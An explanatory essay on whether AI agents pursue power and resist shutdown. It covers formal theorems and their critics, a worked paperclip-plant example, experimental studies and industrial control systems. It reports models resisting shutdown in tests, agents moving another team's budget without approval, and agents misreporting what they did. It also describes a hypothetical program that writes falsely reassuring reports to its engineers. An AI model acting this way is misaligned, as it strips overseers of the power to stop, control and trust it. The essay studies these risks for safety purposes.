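The engineers at the paperclip plant know the program's objective and can do the calculation themselves. In 2021 the AI researcher Alexander Turner and four colleagues published a theorem for cases where nobody knows the objective. It concerns what an agent would do under most of the goals it might have.

In a toy case with four end states, an agent that lets people shut it down ends in the state "off". If it stays on, it can choose to end in state A, B or C. Its reward depends only on the end state, not on how long it takes to get there.

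Four different rewards, say 9, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. In 6 of them the 9 falls on "off", and an agent that always gets the highest reward available will accept shutdown. In the other 18 the 9 falls on A, B or C, and the agent will stay on. So staying on is best for three quarters of the possible goals, although none of them includes a reward for survival itself. Any four different numbers would give the same fraction, because each state has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 orders. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, the fraction would be 99%.

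Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Thorstad, who sets out their theorem in a simplified form, gives their definition of the power an agent has in a state s:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward that the agent could collect from s onwards. R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the rewards the agent might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the toy case, an agent that stays on can expect the best of three rewards, which averages 8 over the 24 orders. An agent in the "off" state gets that state's reward, which averages 4.5.

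The general result compares the futures open to an agent from two states. Suppose that, once we relabel some of the states, every future open from the first has a counterpart among those open from the second, which is roomier. Then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards make the roomier state more powerful than the first as make it less powerful. If the agent also cannot reach the states in question by another route, moving to the roomier state tends to be optimal. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so choosing it tends not to be optimal.

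The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent's total reward is a discounted sum of the rewards for the states it visits.
- Shutdown is one state, or at any rate leaves fewer futures open than staying on.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally. The model contains no training process and no designer who would make some goals more likely than others.
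- The agent follows an optimal policy. A policy is a rule that settles what the agent does in each state, and an optimal one collects as much reward as possible.

The last assumption limits the theorem most. A trained system follows the policy its training produced, which may be far from optimal and may not aim at the reward. The theorem describes optimal policies for most rewards, so predictions about trained systems require evidence from experiments on them.

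In Thorstad's terms, the theorem supports the claim that agents pursue power, provided they are optimal and their goals come from this kind of symmetrical lottery. Turner and colleagues went further, conjecturing that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad argues that the theorem does not reach the catastrophic claim, for three reasons.

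He thinks it answers a different question. In the usual argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown explains why people could not stop a machine that was already trying to take power from them, but not why the machine would try. An agent might keep its options open because it wants to help people or save the whales, and it would still count as seeking power in Turner's sense.

He also doubts that the danger would last. His thought experiment replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it can do only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals give the agent reason to go there. Either this is correct and engineers have an easy way to make machines safe, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same, and the number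 of states is a poor guide to what it will do.

The toy case has the same weakness. Suppose the model included ten versions of "off" that differed only in the colour of the standby light. Ten of the thirteen end states would then be forms of shutdown, and about 77% of the possible goals would favour switching off, although nothing important about the machine had changed. The three-quarters figure therefore depends on how someone divides the outcomes. I think this is the most damaging of the three objections, because the theorem doesn't specify the right way to divide them.

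Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. He imagines that he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he does not think he escaped being one by luck. If we add blackmail and murder as options, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. Similarly, a machine that learned its values from reasonably good training might be very unlikely to end up with a dangerous rearrangement. How unlikely depends on the training, which is not part of the theorem.

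The informal case for catastrophe starts from the likelihood that people will build AI with the wrong goals. Thorstad also argues that a slightly wrong goal is not enough to lead to catastrophe. An AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. He doubts that people would need to specify an advanced system's goals as a crude measure, because language models already understand a good deal about morality. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer quickly and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. However, a chatbot's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent with a task.

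This reassurance applies poorly to industrial optimisers. Thorstad accepts that goals could go badly wrong if people had to write them down as simple formulas, and the objective of a program that tunes a furnace is a simple formula. His objection about luck also doesn't apply to the paperclip plant. Nobody picked that program's objective at random, and it favours preventing the shutdown whenever p is above 1.25%.

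### Gallow's biases

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires could be anything. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random, and works out which choices those desires are likely to make rational. He assumes that on average Sia desires every possible world equally, that her desire for a world is as likely to be above this average as below it by any given amount, and that her desire for one world is independent of her desires for others.

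With only two options and no later choices, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even when the options are staying on and being switched off. The figure in the toy case was three quarters because the agent that stayed on could then choose between A, B and C. If chance made that choice instead, staying on would be worth the average of the three rewards. With rewards of 9, 5, 3 and 1, that average beats the reward for "off" in only 12 of the 24 orders. The advantage of staying on came entirely from the control that followed, so a program that would keep running but could not influence what happened next would not have it.

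When there are three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards those that leave less to chance. He scores each option by squaring the probabilities of its possible results, adding the squares and taking the square root. An option with one certain result scores 1, a coin toss scores about 0.71, and four equally likely results score 0.5. If Sia's desires for each world follow the same bell-shaped curve, she is more likely to choose an option with a higher score, because a sure result is more often either the best or the worst on offer.

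The bias can be small. In an illustration with three options, Sia chooses the one that leaves least to chance about 38% of the time, and the other two about 33% and 29% of the time. Gallow also proves that with n options, Sia chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is a quarter when there are three options.

He finds two more biases, towards keeping Sia's present desires and towards choices that allow more choices later. The first supports one item on Bostrom's list, but he finds no bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources as such. Making herself cleverer might even leave more to chance, since she cannot know what she would choose afterwards. And if her only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time she spends on self-improvement delays the delivery.

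Gallow's results show pursuit only in the sense that some choices become more likely than others. He concludes that they at best weakly support the view that building a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

Gallow's random desires are a poor model of industrial software because a written objective has far more structure. Sia's desire for one world is independent of her desire for any other, so she might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An objective that counts clips gives the same score to any two worlds with the same number of clips, and a higher score to one with more. That structure is why the calculation for the plant gives a definite answer, while Gallow can only give odds.

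### Tarsney's three strengths of convergence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to save what is right in the idea while taking Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms seriously. He considers an agent that always maximises expected utility but whose utilities come from a random draw. He does not say exactly how the draw works. He requires only that it treat all outcomes alike, that it leave every utility function possible, and that it almost never produce an agent to which all outcomes are equal. He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence in a choice between an option that offers more of something, such as power, and one that offers less:

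- In weak convergence, the random agent is at least as likely to choose more as to choose less.
- In strict convergence, it is more likely to choose more.
- In absolute convergence, it chooses more with probability 1.

Tarsney measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. If one option allows every lottery that another does, plus some extra ones, convergence is strict. The agent cannot do worse with the larger range, and for some utility functions it will do better. If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, convergence is absolute, because the agent can get slightly more of whatever it prefers.

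He also compares options that lead to quite different outcomes, by relabelling the outcomes and checking whether one option's range would then fit inside the other's. If it just fits, he can prove only weak convergence, but if it fits with room to spare on every side, convergence is strict.

Survival normally counts as power in this sense. An agent that survives can do nothing, which has roughly the same results as if it no longer existed, or it can do other things. Free information also counts, because the agent can always ignore it. Money and energy may count if they help with every goal.

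Gallow had complained that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results also cover what an agent would give up for power. If an option extends the agent's range in every direction, any such agent will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. But the theorem does not determine how large a risk or sacrifice the agent would accept, and the choice in the paperclip plant depended on that. There, an agent that prevents the shutdown can't make the full 8 million clips, and one that does nothing can't be certain of 7.9 million. Neither range contains the other, so Tarsney's rankings do not apply. He acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs like this.

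He proves that no better definition of power could fill the gap. Suppose an agent facing four possible outcomes must choose between two kinds of control. With a veto, it can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. With a boost, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

An agent that is easy to please may give utility 1 to three of the outcomes and 0 to the fourth. The veto then gives it an expected utility of 1, and the boost 5/6. An agent that is hard to please may give utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. The veto then gives it an expected utility of 1/3, and the boost 1/2. A random agent's more likely choice therefore depends on whether most of the agents that could be drawn are easy or hard to please, and no single ranking of situations by power can predict the choice in both cases.

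Tarsney expects convergence to be more informative about agents that could get absolute or nearly absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, so no agent that maximises expected utility could do better, whatever its goals. An agent with absolute power doesn't have to choose between the veto and the boost, because it can get any result that either would give it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so a machine with a good chance of getting it might give up a lot and take large risks in the attempt. Tarsney's results support the general claim that agents would pursue power, and they come closest to supporting the catastrophic claim in this special case.

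His argument still has a gap, because power in his sense need not come at anyone's expense. If four friends are ordering a pizza and each will go along with whatever another suggests, all four have absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when their goals conflict and they will not give way, as engineers and a program might over whether a plant should keep running.

Tarsney contrasts the case of near-absolute power with a world like the present one, in which many powerful parties check each other and seeking power is risky and uses a lot of resources. He thinks convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what an agent will do in such a world. A program in a paperclip plant is in that position, so to predict whether it would interfere with the switch, an engineer needs to know its objective, what it would give up by interfering and how likely it would be to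 succeed.

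## What a narrow program needs before it behaves this way

The program in the paperclip plant interferes with its off switch whenever the chance of a shutdown is above 1.25%. It can do so because the example gives it four features: its model of the plant includes the switch, its actions can affect the switch, it plans 8,000 hours ahead, and its objective counts every clip. Many industrial programs lack one or more of these features. Changing them one at a time shows roughly which programs could behave this way.

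### The model and the actions

A planning program can only account for what its model contains. Suppose the engineers built the model from data on wire, motors and machine speeds but left out the switch. The program then predicts 8 million clips if it keeps working and 7.9 million if it spends 100 hours on wiring that has no function in the model, so it keeps working, even if the real chance of a shutdown is 50%.

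A program could also learn to interfere by trial and error, without any model of the switch, if one of its actions happened to disable the switch and led to more clips. In the plant, with a 5% chance of a shutdown, disabling the switch gains 300,000 clips on average, but a single shutdown loses 8 million, so the gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The program would need about 135 full runs without interference, or more than 120 years, before the gain was twice the statistical error. A simulator might complete those runs in an afternoon, but the program would learn to disable the switch there only if somebody had included the switch in the simulation.

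Now suppose the model includes the switch, but the program can only set machine speeds, which don't affect whether the engineers stop the plant. Every plan then has the same chance, 1 − p, of going ahead. Multiplying every plan's clip total by 1 − p doesn't change which total is highest, so the program chooses the same speeds as it would without the switch, even though it predicts shutdowns correctly.

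A program can affect whether engineers stop the plant without controlling the switch, because they decide partly from what they see and hear. If running the machines 5% faster raises the chance of a shutdown from 5% to 12%, because the noise worries people, expected output falls from 7.6 million clips to about 7.4 million. The program will keep to the slower speed, and nobody would object. But if it also writes the daily report that the engineers read, a falsely reassuring report would lower the chance of a shutdown without reducing production.

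### Control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines these first two features precisely, using causal influence diagrams. Points in a diagram stand for an agent's decision, the relevant parts of the world, and the agent's utility. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow into the decision means that the agent has the information at the arrow's start when it decides.

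One example is a program that recommends posts to a user to get clicks. Its choice of posts affects clicks directly, and also indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want it to show posts that suit the user, not polarising posts that make the user's clicking more predictable.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable, such as the user's opinions, if it can influence its utility through that variable. The test is to start with an optimal policy and give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision, while the agent's actual decision keeps all its other effects. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is at least one alternative decision for which this substitution would change the expected utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) asks whether the choice would matter if the agent could choose its influence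 on the variable separately from everything else its decision does.

For the clip program, this means imagining that it could have the switch disabled without stopping production. It would make 8 million clips for certain, instead of an expected 8,000,000 × (1 − p), so control of the switch is worth

8,000,000 × p

clips. With p at 5%, that is 400,000 clips. The real price is 100 hours of production, or 100,000 clips, which leaves the gain of 300,000. With p at 1%, control is worth 80,000 clips, less than it costs, so the program leaves the switch alone. It still has a control incentive, because the definition ignores the price.

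A control incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision to the variable and from the variable to the utility. If no arrows lead from the program's decision to the switch, the program cannot affect the switch, even by accident. If the path is complete, the incentive exists for some set of numbers, and an engineer has to check the program's actual numbers to know whether it has the incentive.

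If a program plans with its own model, the engineer should draw one diagram of the things in that model, because the program's choices depend on them, and another of the real wiring. If a path to the switch appears only in the wiring diagram, the program has no reason to disable the switch, but it could still do so by accident.

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* that earlier, broader definitions in this line of research overstated the incentives that shape an agent's behaviour. For example, a clip program would gain from controlling the electricity grid, but this does not influence its behaviour while none of its actions can affect the grid. If the company later connects the program to a wider network, the diagram may gain new arrows, and the program could then have new incentives even though nobody has changed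 its objective.

### How far ahead the program plans

A program that plans only one hour ahead gains nothing from 100 hours of work on the switch, because within that hour the work produces no clips and no benefit. For a program that plans H hours ahead and expects any shutdown at the start, prevention increases the expected number of clips when p is greater than 100/H. The threshold is 1.25% at 8,000 hours, 10% at 1,000 hours and 50% at 200 hours. If the program plans 100 hours ahead or less, prevention never increases the expected number. With a 5% risk, the program would interfere only if it planned more than 2,000 hours ahead, or about twelve weeks.

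An engineer can rely on a short planning horizon to keep a program from disabling its shutdown switch only if disabling the switch is slow. If it took one minute, a program that plans one hour ahead would lose only a sixtieth of that hour's output by doing it, and would interfere when the chance of a shutdown in that hour was above about 1.7%.

A program can also behave as if it planned further ahead than it does. Chess programs look a limited number of moves ahead and then score the resulting position, using the score in place of the moves they haven't calculated. Häggström's chess program learned to give higher scores to positions with rooks on a certain file. If a factory program learned from long runs that high output tends to follow hours that end with the switch not working, it could give such hours extra points and disable the switch while looking only an hour ahead.

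### The shape of the objective

It might seem that a modest goal would solve the problem. Suppose the objective gives one point for each clip up to 5 million and nothing after that. The plant needs 5,000 hours to make them, so it has 3,000 hours to spare. If the program does nothing about the switch, its expected score is

5,000,000 × (1 − p)

and if it prevents the shutdown, it scores 5 million for certain. The 100 hours no longer cost it anything, so prevention scores higher whenever p is above zero. The cap has lowered the threshold from 1.25% to nothing, and the program would now spend up to 3,000 hours on the switch to remove the slightest risk.

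The same cap works much better against resource-seeking. A second production line would double the output, but the program can reach 5 million clips without it, so building one would help only as insurance against a breakdown.

Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, argue for objectives that resemble those of living things. A body keeps its temperature within a range, and too much heat is as bad as too little. A program with a target of 1,000 clips an hour would have no reason to make 1,001. But if the plant were switched off, it would miss the target by 1,000 clips every hour, so the program would still have a reason to prevent a shutdown.

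A more promising change is to have the program treat the engineers' decision to stop the plant as evidence. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a person's request to shut down is evidence that something may go badly wrong, and that an agent concerned about such outcomes would often want to comply. Suppose the clip program's objective counts clips and subtracts harm, and the program predicts that the engineers will stop the plant only when running it would do harm equal to 20 million lost clips. With p at 5%, preventing the shutdown brings 7.9 million clips and an expected harm equal to 1 million, for a score of 6.9 million, compared with 7.6 million for leaving the switch alone. A worn bearing is not a sign of harm, so the program would still stop for maintenance when doing so raised its score.

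This works only if the objective accounts for harm and the program has reason to trust the engineers' judgement. The paperclip maximiser's objective doesn't account for harm. Thorstad thinks that people who expect trouble need to explain why a capable agent would care so little about what humans want, even after an emphatic warning. For a program with a written formula, the explanation may just be that nobody wrote the formula to account for harm.

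### Penalties and their price

Engineers can also subtract points for side effects. If they penalise the clip program for changing the chance that the plant runs, its score becomes

clips − k × (change in the chance of running)

where k is a number of clips that they choose. Preventing a 5% risk of shutdown would then cost 5% of k. If k is 7.9 million, the penalty is 395,000 clips, more than the 300,000 the program would gain, and with this k prevention doesn't pay at any lower value of p, or at any higher one short of certainty.

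The penalty also discourages useful maintenance. A 100-hour stop that removes a 5% risk of a breakdown changes the chance that the plant runs, so the program would skip it and lose 300,000 clips on average, about 4% of its output. To avoid this loss, the engineers would have to tell the program which changes are acceptable, which again means listing things by hand.

General penalties are harder still. A designer who can't foresee every side effect may penalise any difference from what would have happened if the program had done nothing. But making clips always causes some differences, because it uses wire, draws power and heats the building. If the penalty is too small, it won't change what the program does, and if it is too large, the program will score best by making no clips. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power concerned agents with unknown goals, has proposed penalising only changes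 in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, so that it is penalised for gaining power but not for warming the building. All these penalties apply only to effects that the program predicts, so a program whose model leaves out the river beside the plant isn't penalised for discharging hot water into it.

Thorstad describes a different approach, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained learning programs to have no preference between short and long games. The programs moved around a small grid collecting coins, and in some grids they could step on a button that made the game longer, for example five steps instead of two. An ordinary learning program will often press the button, because a longer game gives it time to collect more coins. Cullen's programs were trained to end up with the short game and the long game equally often, and to collect as many coins as they could in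 each. In the experiments they came close to doing both.

Thorstad objects that the lost performance has no upper limit. If the longer game offered a thousand coins, such a program would still play the short one half the time. In the clip plant, if a breakdown counted as the end of a run, the program would not act to avoid breakdowns either. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and argues that engineers should first find out how much resistance to shutdown they face. The loss may be acceptable for software that controls something dangerous, where a shutdown switch that always works matters more than a few hours of output.

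### Three kinds of program

These features vary a great deal between kinds of software. A production scheduler decides which orders go to which machines and when. A process optimiser adjusts setpoints, which are target values for control equipment, such as a furnace temperature. The table compares typical cases of both with a typical language-model agent.

| Feature | Production scheduler | Process optimiser | Language-model agent |
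|---|---|---|---|
| Model includes the switch | Planned stoppages, as fixed dates | Usually not; it covers temperatures, flows and costs | Yes, from its training text and any documents it can open |
| Actions affect the switch | No; it produces a timetable | Rarely; it changes a few setpoints within limits | Depends on its tools and permissions |
| How far ahead it plans | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours | As long as the task lasts |
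| Objective | A formula, such as hours of delay | A formula, such as energy per tonne | A request in words, together with tendencies from training |

The scheduler plans far enough ahead to benefit from avoiding a stoppage, but it treats stoppages as fixed. If a company let it move safety inspections as well as orders, it would acquire a control incentive over the inspections. If its objective counted only late orders, it would then have an incentive to keep postponing inspections. This would look less dramatic than a machine defending its off switch, because people would see only a timetable that kept moving the inspection to the next month.

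A process optimiser with a typical model is unlikely to act to protect itself. It is more likely to cause damage because its objective omits something, such as wear on a furnace lining. The extent of the damage depends on how much control it has over the plant.

The language-model agent comes closest to the program in the example. It can represent an off switch even if nobody added one to its model, and it can plan for hours. It can reach the switch only if people give it tools that allow it to. Its objective is much less clear than a scheduler's. An engineer can read a scheduler's formula and calculate the result, but nobody can do that for a request in English, so researchers have had to run experiments to learn how these agents behave.

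### Runaway behaviour without a plan

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues suspected that language models would pursue instrumental goals more often after heavy reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and repeats those that earn reward. In an early experiment, a model given the task of making money started copying itself, which was not part of the task. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, in *Instrumental Choices* (2026), describe He's tests as narrow and as mixing what models can do with what they tend to do. If a model copies itself in such a test, we learn that it can come up with the idea, but little about how often it would copy itself in actual use.

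*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) looked for runaway maximisation in tasks with no switch and almost no story. It tested two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four kinds of task, with ten trials of 100 steps for each. In one task, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets while both drifted at random. In another, it divided ten units between two goals at each step, and each extra unit was worth less the more that goal already had. The models could see their scores after every step.

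Both models could usually keep a single quantity near its target, but they often failed with two. In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the second quantity rise 287 units above its target by step 28. It added 15 more at step 31, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amounts with a few interruptions. At step 99 it added 325, leaving the quantity 10,984 units above target. In one trial of the dividing task, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first split the units fairly evenly between the two goals. From step 11 it gave all ten units to the first goal, which ended at 1,076 points while the second stayed at 154.

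These runs only partly resemble a paperclip maximiser, which does well by its own measure. GPT-4o mini made its score worse with every addition, even though its input showed this. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a tendency to fall back on maximising and a tendency to continue the pattern of the model's own recent actions. The regular steps of 15, 20 and 25 fit the second explanation well. If it is right, the model was continuing a series of numbers and had no plan.

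Such a series would harm a process whether or not anyone had planned it. The failures also tended to begin after a period of correct behaviour, so a short test might have missed them. However, both models are now old, some trials went well to the end, and the paper gives no overall failure rate. Telling the models to balance the two goals helped considerably. An ordinary upper limit on each addition would have stopped the growing steps, and the model in that trial showed no sign of trying to get around one.

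### Tests with an off switch and a shortcut

The test closest to the clip plant used a list of mathematics problems. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen language models to solve the problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. Schlatter's team counted the model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, did so between 88% and 95% of the time.

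The models had a task to finish and no instruction that the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer instruction to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's resistance only to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the researchers told the model to put shutdown above literally everything else.

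A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, by running the command again, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. A model trying to survive should have resisted harder, so the first results look more like an effect of conflicting orders than of a wish to stay on. This is somewhat reassuring about motives, but an engineer at a plant would still want the switch to work after unclear instructions.

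Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed a test that would separate these explanations better. They gave ten recent models seven office-like tasks on a simulated computer, each with an official route and a shortcut. In one task, the agent had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. It could reduce the service and ask for more money, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it had to submit some analyses before its computer shut down, and it could tamper with the shutdown controls. Each model attempted eight versions of every task three times, making 1,680 runs in total.

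The agents took the shortcut, or something equivalent, in 86 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash did so in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%. The combined rate for the other eight models was 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did it. Each model had only 168 runs, so finding no cases doesn't rule out a rate of one or two per cent.

In the version where the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, agents took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the researchers blocked the official route, this rose to 37 of 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it in about 17 runs if it helped with the task, and in one run if it was useless. The agents were therefore responding to how useful the shortcut was, as the idea of an instrumental goal predicts.

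Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. This may be because raising the stakes doesn't change which option is better. In the clip plant, doubling the points for each clip doubles the score of both plans, so their ranking stays the same. Likewise, an agent that can finish its task by the official route gains nothing from breaking a rule, however much the task matters. In the versions where that route was open, the agents finished nearly 99% of their tasks.

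The records also show little sign of long-term scheming. In 74 of the 83 cases that a separate review confirmed as shortcuts towards the task, the model first tried the official route. When that route was blocked in the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported how much money was still missing and left the task unfinished.

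*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 experimental studies on models released up to mid-2025. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered all of it, and had results that applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of the risk. None of the studies did well on the last criterion. The reviewers add that, for the most dangerous abilities, researchers may never be able to get evidence about behaviour outside the laboratory responsibly, since a fully realistic test could itself do the harm.

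### Whether understanding prevents absurd behaviour

In his paper on power-seeking, Thorstad argued that language models would not pursue a goal to absurd lengths, because they understand what people mean. He contrasted them with much simpler programs, including one that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do the same, and it answered that hoarding keys would be counterproductive, since the game rewards opened chests.

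Thorstad also responds to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which a trained agent is equally likely to have any of the goals that fit its training, so its behaviour in new situations is almost random. He replies that someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake does not then wonder whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Language models also learn general ideas, such as theft, and apply them to new cases.

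There are two claims here, one about what models understand and one about what they do, and the first has good support. The models in the shutdown test changed their behaviour when the instructions became clearer, and GPT-5.5 handled a blocked budget task much as a sensible employee would. Thorstad's argument depends only on a working model of what people want, not on understanding in Searle's sense, and current language models have such a working model to a considerable degree.

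The second claim has more mixed support. Agents in the 2026 test kept to the rules in about 95% of runs, and most of the shortcuts were petty. But in 69 of the 83 confirmed cases, the agent had opened the relevant policy, or another document that set out the limit, before it broke the rule. Opening a document doesn't prove that the agent understood it, but Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved", which is hard to explain by ignorance of what approval means, though it may have been a careless summary rather than a lie. The models in *BioBlue* often did a task correctly for many steps before they went wrong, so whatever understanding they had at the start did not prevent later mistakes.

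Thorstad's own evidence is GPT-4o's answers to questions, and a model's answers can differ from its actions. In one run of the 2026 test, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that limited the cost of a training job, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. But the test does not support the catastrophic claim that Thorstad mainly disputes, because the researchers found no direct evidence that the agents were planning against their users. The test could also have shown little about extreme behaviour, since each agent worked alone for a short time and could do no lasting damage outside the simulation.

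An agent's understanding of the rules is useful, but it cannot replace limits on what the agent can do. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran three tasks with the official route blocked, using the two Gemini models, which took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving them an approved way to report the block. Most of the remaining cases came from the budget task, where the agent still had a tool that could move another team's money. Removing that tool would have prevented the transfer whether or not the agent understood the rules.

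## How software controls a plant, and how much authority optimisers have

A program's authority is the range of commands it can have carried out without a person's approval. Factory engineers set this range by deciding which equipment the program can reach and which values it can change, just as taking away the money-transfer tool limits what an office agent can do. The thermostat in the factory canteen has full authority over one radiator. An optimiser with authority over a furnace could do more harm, and how much more depends on what else in the plant would stop a bad command.

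### The control loop

Suppose the paperclip plant also sells clips with a coloured plastic coating, which hardens in a gas-fired oven. A hotter oven hardens the plastic sooner, so the line can run faster, but above 200°C the plastic starts to break down and gives off harmful fumes. A manager wants more coated clips, so somebody has to raise the oven's temperature from 190°C to 195°C.

In a 2023 guide to operational technology security, NIST, the American standards institute, describes the control loop that would do this. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and works out a command for an actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats. In the oven, the sensor is a temperature probe and the actuator is a gas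 valve. The controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs this loop all day.

Engineers call this feedback control, because the result of each command affects the next one. Without feedback, the valve would stay at a fixed opening and the oven would cool whenever the factory did. Many controllers calculate the valve opening u with a formula known as proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

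u = Kp × e + Ki × S + Kd × r

Here e is the error (the setpoint minus the measured temperature), S is the running total of past errors, and r is the rate at which the error is changing. Kp, Ki and Kd are numbers an engineer tunes for the particular oven.

If Kp is 4% per degree, raising the setpoint by 5°C immediately opens the valve by a further 20%, and this extra opening shrinks as the oven warms. The proportional term alone would leave the oven short of 195°C, because it adds nothing once the error is zero, and a hotter oven needs more gas to hold its temperature. The running total of the error supplies the lasting increase in gas, since it keeps growing until the error is zero. The last term cuts the gas when the temperature is rising fast, which reduces overshoot.

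The formula has no term for clips or fumes. If somebody entered a setpoint of 250°C, the same arithmetic would open the valve wider, unless an engineer had programmed a maximum. A PLC running this formula is not an optimiser, because it does not search for anything. An optimiser usually works one step above the PLC and chooses the setpoint.

### Levels and network zones

An operator can type 195°C into a human-machine interface, the screen that shows the state of the process and accepts new setpoints. In a larger plant, supervisory software sends setpoints to many controllers at once. At a single site, such as a refinery, this software is part of a distributed control system (DCS). Pipelines, railways and power grids use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, in which a control centre collects readings from distant sites, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, and can send new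 setpoints back.

Engineers often arrange this equipment in numbered levels, a scheme called the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the American infrastructure security agency CISA and eight partners, lists typical uses of AI at each level. The table adds the coating line as an example.

| Level | Equipment | In the coating line | Typical use of AI |
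|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Temperature probe, gas valve | Source of data for training |
| 1 | Local controllers | The oven's PLC | Small trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator's screen, supervisory software | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Production schedule, archive of readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
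| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, accounts, email | Language models and agents for office work |

The manager's request starts as an order on the business network. It becomes a production target at level 3, a setpoint at level 2, a valve command at level 1 and a movement of the valve at level 0. Readings travel back up through the levels. A program in the sales office can order more clips, but in a plant with this layout it cannot send a command that moves the gas valve directly.

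Plants also separate the levels into network zones, with firewalls that let through only approved traffic. A buffer zone often sits between the business network and the plant, and its servers exchange data with both sides so that neither connects to the other directly. A one-way gateway is stricter, because its hardware lets readings out and nothing in. An AI system that gets its data through such a gateway can predict and advise, but it can't send commands to the oven.

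Real plants are often less tidy than the model. NIST explains that control equipment used to be isolated and run on specialised hardware. Companies have been replacing it with ordinary network technology, which is cheaper and gives offices and remote engineers access. Attackers can also use those connections, but an optimiser with authority does not have to break in, because the company gives it access.

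### Protections that do not depend on the controller

Plants with dangerous processes usually have a second set of equipment that can override the controller. NIST describes a safety instrumented system as sensors, logic and actuators meant to bring the process to a safe state when it passes a fixed threshold. In the oven, this could be a second temperature probe and a second gas valve that closes at 205°C. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. Provided the two systems are separate, no setpoint from the optimiser can change the trip.

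A plant's control and safety systems were once routinely kept separate, with no connection between them. Some newer products combine the two functions, or let them communicate, so that operators can see what the safety system is doing. These products have to meet the same international standard, IEC 61511, as separate systems. Engineers also have to make sure that the connection can't carry commands that alter the safety system.

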